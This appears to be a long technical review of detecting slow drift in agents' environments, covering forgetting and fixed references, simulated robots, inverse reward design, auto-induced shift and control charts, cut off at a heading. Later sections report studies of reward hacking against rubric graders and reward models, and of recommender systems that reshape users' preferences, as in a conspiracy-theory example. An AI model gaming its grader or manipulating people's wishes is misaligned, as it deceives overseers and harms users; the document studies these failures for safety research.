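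An operator who logged these alarms would see nine moves in the same direction, which is strong evidence of drift. But people often use ADWIN only to keep an estimate up to date. Komiyama and colleagues, for example, use it in an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and restarts learning when the payoffs change. This is a sensible way to collect reward, but it gives an operator no reason to check the log.

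### Which speeds each design can see

The table gives the results for the settings above, with speeds in standard deviations per step. A climb counts as visible if it is fast enough for a typical reading, comparison or running total to reach the alarm limit.

| Design | Slowest visible climb | What happens at 0.002 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, threshold 3 | Any speed | Half of readings raise an alarm by step 1,500 |
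| Forgetting at 0.02, spread kept at 1 | 0.06 | Alarm rate 0.28% |
| The same, with the spread re-fitted | None | Alarm rate 0.27% |
| The same, with a gate and the spread kept at 1 | 0.029 | Alarm rate 0.28% |
| Cumulative sum on a forgetting reference, allowance 0.5 | 0.01 | Total keeps returning to zero |
| Two windows of 50 | 0.012 | z = 0.5 |
| Two windows of 165 | 0.002 | z = 3 |
| ADWIN | Any speed, if the climb lasts | First alarm after about 1,000 steps, then one every 500 |
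| ADWIN, window capped at 500 readings | 0.007 | No alarm expected |

Except for the fixed reference and ADWIN with unlimited memory, every design that can detect a climb will miss one slower than some minimum speed, which is determined by a setting chosen in advance. ADWIN also has a minimum speed if its memory is limited.

For a given average speed, steady drift is the hardest to detect. Real drift often comes in spurts, which temporarily widen the gap between the world and the reference. If the world in the example covered the same 10 standard deviations in ten jumps of 1, with long pauses between them, each jump would at first raise the alarm rate to about 2.3%. An operator would probably still miss this, because each jump adds only about 0.4 alarms on average before the reference catches up.

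Longer windows make every slow change visible, including ordinary ones. Suppose a sensor that takes ten readings a second drifts by 10 standard deviations over a 90-day season, or 0.00000013 standard deviations per reading. If the readings were independent, two windows of about three hours each would be enough to detect the drift. The difference between the windows would be 0.013 standard deviations, close to the effect of the ageing lamps in section 2. The ordinary change of light between morning and noon would be far larger, so a detector tuned to catch the seasonal drift would raise an alarm nearly every time it compared two windows.

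### Simulated robots with a drifting sensor

In the preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested slow drift on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the four-legged Ant. Hong trained an agent to move each robot and a neural network to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. The novelty signal was the network's squared prediction error.

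Each test run lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing offset to the velocity readings, equal to ε times the number of steps since the drift began. He tried 16 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of settings, and three families of detector:

- The first smooths the prediction error and raises an alarm when it stays several standard deviations above its pre-drift level for a number of steps in a row.
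- The second applies a similar rule to the variance of the error over the last 50 steps.
- The third compares the latest errors directly with the 95th or 99th percentile of the pre-drift errors.

With every detector, the share of runs that raised an alarm jumped from about 0% to about 100% within a narrow range of ε. This threshold depended on the robot and the detector's settings. The table shows the range for the first family. The last column, 700ε, is the offset that such a drift would reach by the end of a full run.

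| Robot | Prediction error without drift | Threshold value of ε | Offset after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.2–2.8 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.2–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |

A more accurate model did not help. Hopper had the most predictable sensors but the highest threshold, and making the network eight times wider barely changed the thresholds. Hong explains that the first family of detectors divides the error by its normal spread, which shrinks along with the error, so drift must be just as large relative to the noise to be detected.

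In Hong's experiment, noise hid the drift below the threshold. Hong calls this drift "absorbed", but his detectors did not adapt to it. They compared every error with a baseline from the first 300 steps and never updated it. The threshold probably also depends on the length of the run. With a fixed baseline, a drift half as fast reaches the same offset in twice the time, so the detectors should catch smaller values of ε in longer runs. Hong tested only one length. Because the baseline was fixed, the experiment is a favourable case for detecting slow drift, and a re-fitted baseline would probably do worse.

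The lower ends of the thresholds are also somewhat doubtful. Hong measured false alarms at ε = 0.0001, assuming that so small a drift is effectively none, but this is also the lowest threshold he reports for Ant. For Walker2d, detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs at that setting. After he corrected for this, the Walker2d threshold was about 0.002 for every version of the first detector.

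The detectors failed differently on Hopper, where the robot fell on average 25 steps after the drift began at ε = 0.05. None of them raised an alarm, because they needed about 50 steps of data. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness". About half of the Hopper runs ended in a fall even with almost no drift, which qualifies the result. Still, an offset of about 1.25 was enough to topple the robot, and the thresholds in the table correspond to much larger offsets. The smallest change a detector can pick up has no particular relation to the size of change that does harm.

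Hong also tried a cumulative-sum test, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. He attributes this to the prediction errors, which wander during a run even when nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues found something similar when they compared errors at the start and end of clean runs. The arithmetic above assumes steady noise, so real detectors need higher limits than it suggests and can't detect drift as slow as it implies.

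### Periodic drift

In a second set of runs, Hong replaced the growing sensor offset with a sine wave of height ε and a period of 100 steps. His most surprising claim is that no detector flagged this offset on any robot, even at ε = 0.5. He argues that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift.

This explanation doesn't work for squared errors. If an offset changes a prediction error from r to r + u, the squared error becomes (r + u)². When r averages zero, the offset raises the average squared error by u², whether u is positive or negative. The percentile detector also works on only five steps at a time, a twentieth of a cycle, so nothing can cancel over a full cycle.

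Two other explanations are more plausible. The first is that the growing offset becomes much larger than the wave. At the same ε, the offset reaches 700ε by the end of a run, while the wave never exceeds ε. Hong supports his claim with a comparison at ε = 0.01, in which the growing drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level and the wave left it at 0.8 times. But in that comparison the growing offset reached as much as 7, while the wave stayed below 0.01.

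Size can't be the whole explanation, because for three of the four robots the most sensitive detectors apparently noticed growing offsets that ended below 0.5, the height of the largest wave. The second explanation is that successive observations share nearly the same offset. A network that has learned to predict "the same as now, plus a small change" includes the current offset in its prediction, so the offset mostly cancels out of the error. This leaves the change in the offset from one step to the next, which is at most 0.03 for the largest wave. A growing offset changes even less per step at these speeds, but it might eventually push the observations so far from the training data that the network's predictions fail.

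We can't tell from Hong's data which explanation is right. He could test them by letting the offset grow to 0.5, holding it there, and comparing the results with those from a wave of height 0.5. He would also have to explain why detectors that raised false alarms in at least 12% of Walker2d runs had a detection rate near zero under the wave. Until then, the periodic result is weak evidence for any general limit on detecting cycles.

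### When classical detectors do not fire

Miao, Yang and Cai (2026), in *AdaptLSTM*, trained a neural network to forecast the load on Alibaba's servers, then changed the test data in four ways: gradually, suddenly, in a repeating cycle, and with gradual and sudden change combined. They ran three standard detectors on the forecast errors. ADWIN and DDM, which tracks a model's error rate, raised no alarms in 301 steps on either of two data sets. The Page-Hinkley test, a form of cumulative sum, raised between zero and five. At first, these results look like strong evidence against re-fitted references.

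The detectors failed on sudden drift as well as gradual drift, so slow change cannot be the reason. Miao and colleagues attribute the failures to the scale of the errors, since these detectors were built for the error rates of classifiers. They report that drift raised the average error on the first data set by only about 5%, which is a difference of 0.025 under their rescaling. By section 4's formula, the smallest difference ADWIN could detect in the middle of so short a stream is about 0.13, so we would expect it to miss this drift.

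The result on the second data set is harder to explain. The sudden shift there made the average error over the run about four times as high as on undisturbed data. With the settings that Miao and colleagues describe, ADWIN should have raised an alarm within about 30 readings of the shift. A problem with that test seems more likely than a limit of the method.

The paper's own detector has a fixed reference, the average error on held-out data, and fires when the average of recent errors exceeds it by any amount. On the first data set, it fired 36 to 42 times in the four drift scenarios and 35 times when the researchers had added no drift. They attribute those 35 firings to mild natural drift in the data, which is possible, but a rule without any margin will fire often on noise alone. When they examined 20 of the detector's worst errors, they found that under gradual drift the first update typically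 came 30 to 50 steps late. The paper is useful evidence about saving computation during re-training, but it provides very little evidence about whether re-fitting hides drift.

### The missing comparison

The experiment closest to a direct test changes the model and keeps the detector the same. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) used an external Page-Hinkley test to monitor a classifier's errors. The classifier was either the adaptive random forest from section 4 or a forest with no mechanism for replacing trees. On simulated financial data, the test detected none of the 1,080 shifts with the adaptive forest and 913 with the other.

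The adaptive forest corrected its errors before the test could accumulate enough of them to raise an alarm. Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams with parts of the adaptation switched off to see which mattered. Small updates within existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the errors that adaptation removed. Replacing trees removed few errors, but it still affected detection. With a high alarm limit, the test detected 49 of 100 shifts when the forest could not replace trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it could replace them freely.

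Larger shifts were sometimes harder to detect, because they made the forest adapt faster. With a moderate alarm limit, the test missed all shifts that raised the error rate by less than 11 percentage points, caught 92% of those that raised it by about 33 points, and caught 4% of those that raised it by 50 points.

This problem affects tests that accumulate evidence, but ADWIN, which compares windows, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 shifts with the adaptive forest and 959 with the non-adaptive one. The Page-Hinkley test recovered some of its detections when the adaptive forest's own detectors ran only every 32 steps. Turning adaptation off restores the signal but lowers accuracy, by about 24 percentage points after the most severe shift.

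If an agent's novelty score is its world model's prediction error, continued learning can remove the error that would signal a change, even if the detector's reference never changes. But Minato and colleagues describe their study as one of abrupt change and leave gradual drift to future work, although the financial shifts took between 100 and 1,000 steps.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a fixed reference and a re-fitted one on the same slow drift. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* uses a moving reference on one data set and a fixed reference on another, so its results can't be used to compare the two. The case against re-fitting therefore depends on arithmetic, which holds for steady climbs and independent noise but hasn't been tested on an agent.

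The experiment would take little extra work. Hong's robots could run with two copies of each detector, one that keeps its baseline from the first 300 steps and one that forgets old data at a fixed rate. If the same arithmetic holds for the robots, both copies should give the same results on sudden faults. Longer runs should let the fixed-baseline copy detect slower drifts, but not the forgetting copy.

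## When the missed change makes the reward wrong

It does no harm for a re-fitted reference to absorb a slow change if the designed reward guides the agent as well after the change as before. If it doesn't, the agent needs some other reason to be careful. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues from section 1, provides one by comparing the current world with the world the designer had in mind, so the agent's caution depends on how good its record of that earlier world is.

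### The designed reward as evidence

The method begins with a model of the designer. She knows what she wants (the true reward) and pictures the environment in which the agent will work (the training environment). She is more likely to write a given reward function if it would make the agent behave well there by her own standard:

P(designed reward | true reward) = exp(β × V) / Z

Here V is the true value of what an agent would do in the training environment if it maximised the designed reward, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z adds up exp(β × V) over all the rewards she could have written. The agent knows which reward she wrote, so it can reverse the model with Bayes' rule:

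P(true reward | designed reward) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) / Z

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the robot initially considers two possible true rewards equally likely. In one, lava is harmless, and in the other, crossing it reduces the reward by 10. A detour around the lava reduces the reward by 2. The designer could have written a reward with a lava penalty, which would send the robot on the detour, or one without, which would send it straight ahead, and she wrote the one without.

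If the training environment had no lava, rewards with and without a lava penalty would have led to the same behaviour there. The designer was equally likely to write either, so the chance that lava is dangerous stays at 50%. If the training environment did have lava, a designer with β = 1 who knew that lava had a reward of −10 would have left out the penalty with probability 0.0003, while one who thought lava harmless would have left it out with probability 0.88. The missing penalty then lowers the chance that lava is dangerous from 50% to about 0.04%.

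Z is hard to compute because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of these rewards or have the agent act as if the designer had demonstrated the right behaviour β times.

The agent then plans for the worst case. It samples a set of reward functions that could still plausibly be the true one, scores each step of a route by the lowest value any of them gives it, and picks the route with the highest total. Taking the worst case at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route.

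The researchers tested this on small maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder version, the robot had no category for lava, only 50 numbers for each cell, with a different typical pattern for each terrain. When the designer's reward was a direct function of those numbers, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple version. When a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse. A robot that took the designer's reward literally was likely to find at least one lava cell labelled as the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer the reward from the classifier's output, which made it harder to fit the designer's behaviour while keeping the right amount of uncertainty about the reward.

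### How re-fitting removes the caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never update the training environment, so their method has a fixed reference. Adding re-fitting could undo the method's caution in two places.

First, the inference can go wrong. If the robot adds whatever it has recently driven through to its record of the training environment, that record will eventually include lava. The robot would then take the lack of a penalty for lava as the designer's approval, as in the 0.04% case, although she had never thought about it.

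The other place is planning. Worst-case scores depend on which features are assigned zero reward, because rewards are meaningful only relative to one another. Of the three zero points the researchers tried, the average features of the training environment worked best. A robot using this zero point tends to seek conditions like those in training.

Suppose the ground on the robot's usual path slowly becomes more like lava. On a scale from 0 for cool dirt to 1 for lava, its score rises by 0.002 a day. The designer wrote nothing about this feature, so its plausible weights run from −10 to +10. After 150 days, the path is at 0.3, while a detour over cool ground is still at 0.

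| Zero point | Worst case, usual path | Worst case, cool detour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Average of the last 14 days, 0.285 | −0.15 | −2.85 |

With the fixed zero point, the robot takes the detour. With the re-fitted one, cool ground has become the unusual option, so the weight of +10 penalises leaving the heat. The robot's caution therefore keeps it on the path and pushes it towards the lava.

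This reversal depends on the robot treating lava-like ground as possibly good. If it treated such ground as harmless at best, the path would score −0.15 and the detour 0. The robot would still take the path whenever that saved more than 0.15 in travel penalties, whereas under the fixed zero point the saving would have to exceed 3.

Follow-up work enlarges the familiar region more safely by going back to the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have her compare reward functions, and they choose the questions whose answers would give the agent the most information. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has her write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as independent evidence. In both methods, a new situation becomes familiar only after the designer has considered it.

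*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a more recent method related to worst-case planning. It assumes that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to the designed one, and trains the agent against the worst of these functions. But a correlation always holds over some range of situations, so this method also needs a reference.

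### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a designed reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. On wet floor it skids and soaks the boxes, so a parcel is worth 1 − 4w to the owner, where w is the share of the floor that is wet. When she wrote the reward, w was 0.05 and a parcel was worth 0.8, so she wanted the robot to deliver as many parcels as possible. A reward of 1 per parcel achieved that.

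The roof then starts to leak, and w rises by 0.001 a day. The detector measures w once a day with a standard deviation of 0.03, compares the reading with the average of the previous 14 days, and raises an alarm if they differ by three standard deviations. Those 14 readings are 7.5 days old on average, so their average lags the current value by 0.0075, a quarter of a standard deviation.

| Day | Wet share | Re-fitted reference | Designed reward per parcel | True value per parcel |
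|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.1425 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.2425 | 1 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.4425 | 1 | −0.8 |

The leak never brings a typical reading close to the threshold. Chance still causes an occasional alarm, and the lag raises the daily probability of one from 0.27% to about 0.35%. That makes an average of 0.7 alarms over the first 200 days, compared with 0.5 on a floor that stays dry. After day 200, every delivery does more harm than good, and by day 400 the losses have cancelled the owner's earlier gains. The robot collects its designed reward at the same rate throughout.

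A fixed reference at 0.05 would have an even chance of raising an alarm by about day 42, when a parcel would still be worth 0.63. The 14-day reference does somewhat better on a faster leak. If w rose by 0.004 a day, a parcel would be worth nothing after 50 days, the lag would be one standard deviation, and the detector would raise about one alarm in that time. An operator who investigated would find the floor only slightly wetter than the week before.

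### When the value changes and the states do not

The wet floor is a reward-relevant shift that a detector could have caught, because the states moved into a region where the designed reward fails. The evidence was in the readings, but re-fitting the reference removed it.

Now suppose the roof is sound and w stays at 0.05, but the warehouse's main customer gradually replaces bottled water with flour, in the same boxes. Damp does far more damage to flour, so the 4 in the formula grows to 20, and a parcel is worth 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0. The floor, the boxes and the routes stay the same, so no detector that examines only states can raise a justified alarm, as with the seed on the dirt path in section 1.

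*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes changes in the starting state, in how the world responds to actions, in what the agent observes, and in the reward. It gives an example of each in a small grid game. When the world's response changes, obstacles that used to stand still move one cell per step. When the reward changes, the grid looks the same, but the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the prize for reaching the target both drop from 10 to 1, and the penalty for each movement rises from 0.0001 to 0.1.

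An agent in such a game receives the new rewards, so it can notice that they have changed. But the warehouse robot computes its reward from the owner's old formula, so it gets 1 per parcel whatever is inside. Only the customer and the people who open the boxes know about the flour.

Which of the two cases a change falls into depends partly on the sensors. A robot that weighed its parcels might detect the flour, which would turn the second case into the first. But someone would have to install the scales before knowing that weight mattered.

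### Drift that the agent causes

The floor might also be wet because the robot brings in rain from the yard, and then the better it gets at earning its designed reward, the sooner that reward becomes wrong. Suppose it delivers 100 parcels a day and each trip adds 0.00001 to w, which gives the same 0.001 a day as the leak. If the robot learns to deliver 200 parcels a day, its designed reward doubles, but w also rises twice as fast, so a parcel becomes worthless on day 100 instead of day 200. The detector still raises fewer than one alarm on average before that day.

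*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a program's inputs that its own behaviour causes. The main example is a news recommender that its designers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, changing who visits, and repeated exposure to a story may raise a reader's interest in it, changing what that reader wants. These two changes correspond roughly to the two kinds of reward-relevant shift.

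They first built minimal tests. In one, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. The researchers set the agent to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect, and ordinary learning algorithms did. Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, giving up reward now to improve the situation they would face later, even though the reward they were set to maximise had not changed.

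The second experiment simulated the news recommender with both kinds of audience change built in. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the audience. The extra drift appeared only in learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Weaker learners caused less drift than the baseline.

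Because Krueger and colleagues wrote the drift into the simulation, the results don't show how common it is on real platforms. They do suggest that a detector based on prediction error would fail here, since the error falls as the audience narrows. The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it doesn't benefit from changes it made. It worked in the minimal tests, though not perfectly, and failed in the recommender.

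*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) formally separates change caused by an agent from outside change. It covers agents that keep revising the software around their own model, and the mix of tasks they meet can depend on both the agent's current version and outside conditions. A new version can therefore be compared with the current one in two ways, either on the tasks the current version meets or with each version on the tasks it would itself bring about. The robot that makes 200 deliveries a day wins the first comparison, which uses today's floor, but loses the second, which uses the floor each robot would create. The owner can test the faster robot only on today's floor before adopting it.

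### People whose wishes the agent can change

The same problem is harder when the agent can change what the designer or user wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add a variable for the person's state of mind to the usual model of an agent's decisions. This state determines how the person evaluates what happens, and the agent's actions can alter it.

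In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate this at −100 at first, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates the same content at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step accepts the first −100 because the later ratings outweigh it, and it comes out ahead from the third step. Bob's later ratings are sincere, but the original Bob would have been horrified.

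Holding the system to Bob's initial wishes avoids this if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will steer him back whenever he begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues add that regularly retraining the system on his current wishes may not help, because someone in his position may confirm that they want to stay there. Such retraining is re-fitting applied to wishes instead of states. It has the same weakness, since each update starts from what the previous period produced.

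They compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One objective allows only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction qualifies. This caution resembles that of the robot that steers around the pot of gold.

The examples are small and use invented numbers, so they show that such incentives can arise, but not how strong they are in deployed systems. Carroll and colleagues also point out that telling a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The structure of the problem therefore doesn't always settle whether a change in someone's wishes is corruption or progress. Even a detector with perfect data on those wishes would leave that question open.

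### Reward models and a shifting policy

Language models provide the best-measured cases of agent-caused drift, because their reward often comes from a second model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from an early version of the language model, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to raise the reward model's score, and its answers gradually move away from the ones people compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model that is accurate on the original comparisons may still score the trained model's answers poorly.

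*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Even with unlimited comparisons of early answers, the reward model only becomes the best one available for those answers. Later answers generally need different parameters, so the mismatch can begin with the second update to the policy. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, which is a safe assumption in practice. In a toy problem with a very small reward model, the true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

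Automatic graders show the same pattern on a larger scale. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained language models on medical and science questions, with a cheap model grading each answer against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on a different benchmark and had both the cheap grader and a stronger one score the answers. On the medical test, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger grader's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the cheap grader's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On the science test, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

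Yang and colleagues then left out a random part of the criteria at every step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. The table gives results for their largest model.

| Test | Criteria used in training | Best score, stronger grader | Average score, steps 400–600 | Training reward, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | All | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Medical | About half, redrawn each step | 31.5 | 30.1 | 97.6 |
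| Science | All | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| Science | About half, redrawn each step | 69.8 | 57.4 | 95.7 |

Random omission slowed the decline without stopping it. The training reward, in the last column, was nearly perfect in all four runs, which would have reassured anyone who watched nothing else. A constant bias in the stronger grader would shift the whole curve by the same amount, so it could not have produced the decline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that changed with the answers could have, but the criteria that the cheap grader wrongly marked as met suggest that template-like answers were the cause instead.

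*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and notes that nobody can observe true quality during training. The bias can be trivial at first. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies, which matters little until a policy learns to apologise.

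Not every grader fails this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a small language model through 100 training steps and checked all 25,600 of its answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's accuracy throughout, so it never overstated the model's performance. This is good evidence that a reward can stay valid while the policy changes. But the questions had definite right answers, and 100 steps is less than half the time it took for this failure to appear in the medical runs.

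Re-fitting has also worked here when it included new judgements. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the whole cycle four times, each time collecting fresh comparisons of the latest model's answers from a larger reward model instead of human judges. The reward models became more robust each round, though gains shrank after the third for most variants, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than training on the latest alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) similarly found that graders trained on other models' answers improved on their own validation data but did not improve the model that learned from them.

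One result from Ackermann and colleagues goes further and supports re-fitting without new judgements. Training usually penalises a language model for moving away from its starting version. When they instead penalised distance from the previous stage's version and left the reward model unchanged, the share of answers that beat a reference answer rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. This was about two thirds of the gain from their full method, which also retrained the reward model on re-weighted old data.

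So a fixed reference can hold an agent back while its reward is still sound. The result comes from a single training run, evaluated by a larger reward model. Moving the reference also loosens the restraint. Ackermann and colleagues tried loosening the original penalty instead, which helped, but less than the full method. Their main results cover only two or three stages, so they don't show what happens after the reference has moved many times.

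### Most drift is harmless

Krueger and colleagues stress that agent-caused drift is not bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, as it is meant to. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about influence on people, which is the main purpose of a teaching assistant. Drift from outside causes is often harmless too, like the ageing lamps in section 2, so people soon ignore a detector that reports all of it.

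The warehouse example shows roughly when it is worth investigating every report. Suppose 40 measured quantities drift noticeably in a year, one of them is the wet floor, and each investigation costs the value of 50 dry parcels. Investigating everything then costs 2,000 parcels. If the robot delivers 100 parcels a day and nobody notices the water, the losses between day 200 and the end of the year come to about 5,500, so investigating is worthwhile. If a harmful drift of this size occurs only once in ten years, investigating costs 20,000 parcels to save 5,500, so ignoring the reports is reasonable unless the damage would otherwise continue well beyond the first year.

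A natural compromise is to report only drift in features that matter for the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested something close to this on language models that write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The method lowers the reward of answers that seem unfamiliar. It worked well when it measured familiarity with the reward model's internal features, but much worse at every penalty strength when it used the random networks of section 4.

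Those features cover only what the reward already depends on. The warehouse robot's reward counts parcels, so a detector built on its features would track deliveries but not the floor. If the owner had known that water mattered, she could have written 1 − 4w from the start. Unless she checks the condition of the parcels that arrive, she must choose between a detector that reports many harmless changes and one that misses the change she didn't foresee.

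## Updating the reference without losing the starting point

Statisticians who monitor factories faced a version of this problem long before novelty detectors for agents existed. A control chart compares each reading from a process with limits around an average, as in the piston-ring example of section 1. The limits come from a starting sample, and a small sample gives inaccurate limits. Later readings can improve them, unless the process has shifted. Rules for updating the limits without including shifted readings are called "cautious parameter learning".

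A piston ring has one correct diameter, so engineers update the limits on a factory chart only to estimate that diameter better, and they can give every reading since the start equal weight. An agent's detector in an open world updates because normal conditions change, so the detectors of section 4 mostly discount old readings.

### Fixed and updated limits

*Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability* (Zago and Capizzi, 2023) describes fixed and continually updated limits as two ends of a trade-off between variance and bias. Variance here is the error from estimating with a small sample. The average of 50 readings is typically off by 0.14 standard deviations, and fixed limits never correct that error. Bias is the error from including shifted readings in the estimate. Some statisticians widen fixed limits to keep false alarms rare despite the small-sample error,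 but *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning* (Capizzi and Masarotto, 2020) points out that wider limits make real changes harder to detect.

Self-starting charts update after every reading and, according to *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019), can begin with as few as three readings. Their false alarms are as rare as if the engineer had known the true average from the start, provided she collects new starting readings after every restart. Each restart therefore discards the record of earlier conditions.

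An updating chart has a limited time to detect a shift before absorbing it. Capizzi and Zago (2022), in *Implementation of self-starting monitoring schemes based on online parameter learning*, call this time the "window of opportunity" and say that charts miss small and early shifts most often. Early shifts are hard to detect because a chart with few readings absorbs them faster. If a chart averages all its readings and the process jumps by one standard deviation after 50 readings, the average closes half the gap in another 50. If the jump comes after 1,000 readings, closing half the gap takes another 1,000. With a threshold of 3 and a constant spread, the chance of an alarm before the gap halves is a little over 40% after 50 readings and practically 100% after 1,000. A detector that forgets old data at a rate of 0.02 doesn't gain from a long history, because its gap always halves in about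 34 steps.

Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, measured how much a chart's performance suffers when its limits absorb shifted data. They simulated 100,000 charts in each of 16 scenarios. The charts began with 5 or 200 samples of five readings and updated their limits until they had processed 2,000 samples. In one group of scenarios, each healthy sample had a 1% chance of starting a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, which lasted until the chart raised an alarm. In half of these scenarios, an operator then found the cause and removed all the shifted data. In the others, the operator could not tell real alarms from false ones, so the chart discarded only the sample that set off the alarm.

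The table gives the average number of healthy samples between false alarms after updating ended, for charts that began with 200 samples. The last column is for charts fitted directly to 2,000 healthy samples.

| Chart | Cause found | Cause unknown | 2,000 healthy samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart (the threshold rule of section 1) | 371 | 208 | 371 |
| Cumulative sum | 344 | 226 | 347 |
| Exponentially weighted average | 344 | 205 | 346 |

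Without a known cause, false alarms became much more frequent, because the reference had moved towards the shifted state and the original healthy process now looked unusual. Shewhart charts that began with only 5 samples did even worse, at 143. Larger shifts did not harm the Shewhart chart, because it caught 93% of samples that had shifted by 2 standard deviations, so hardly any entered the average. The danger therefore comes from changes too small to detect quickly, and each step of a slow drift is such a change.

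### Waiting for evidence that nothing has changed

Capizzi and Masarotto propose delaying each update until the recent readings look healthy. Their chart keeps the old average and standard deviation, and adds up the squared deviations of the readings since the last update. It updates when

sum of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)² < A × d − B

The suggested values are A = 1.5 and B = 50, and d is the number of readings since the last update. A healthy reading adds 1 to the left side on average, so the chart updates after about 100 readings. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations raises that average to 1.25 and delays the update to about 200 readings. If the shift exceeds 0.71 standard deviations, the left side grows faster than the right and the updates normally stop.

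Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, agree that a chart should update only with sufficient evidence that the process is healthy, but found that this rule often lets charts update on shifted readings. In their simulation of 6,000 Shewhart charts, with 50 starting readings each and a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, more than 60% updated on shifted data before raising their first alarm.

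Updating the reference with readings from a process that has already shifted could still improve detection. With 50 starting readings, the chart needs limits 3.61 standard deviations from its average to keep false alarms reliably rare. With 165 readings, it needs only 3.26. If 115 of those readings come from a process that has shifted up by 0.25 standard deviations, the average rises by about 0.17, but the upper limit still ends up lower than before because the better estimate more than offsets the bias. With 500 starting readings this advantage is mostly gone, and Huberts and colleagues advise engineers with that many to consider not updating.

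They also suggest choosing A and B from the size of the starting sample and the smallest shift that matters. For 50 readings and a shift of 0.5, their formulas give A = 2 and B = 50, which is less cautious than the original rule. On 340 measurements of how tightly a truck maker had fastened its engine bolts, the new settings raised an alarm at about the 220th measurement, compared with the 255th for the old ones. One data set with a sudden jump is weak evidence for the formulas.

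Zago and Capizzi instead make an update less likely whenever the chart shows signs of a shift. In the simplest version, the chart re-estimates its average from all the data when there is no such sign, and otherwise keeps the previous estimate. In their simulations, this detected small and early shifts better than constant updating, and larger or later ones about equally well. They illustrate the method with the sudden rise in intensive-care patients in New York in 2020.

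### The same rules on a slow climb

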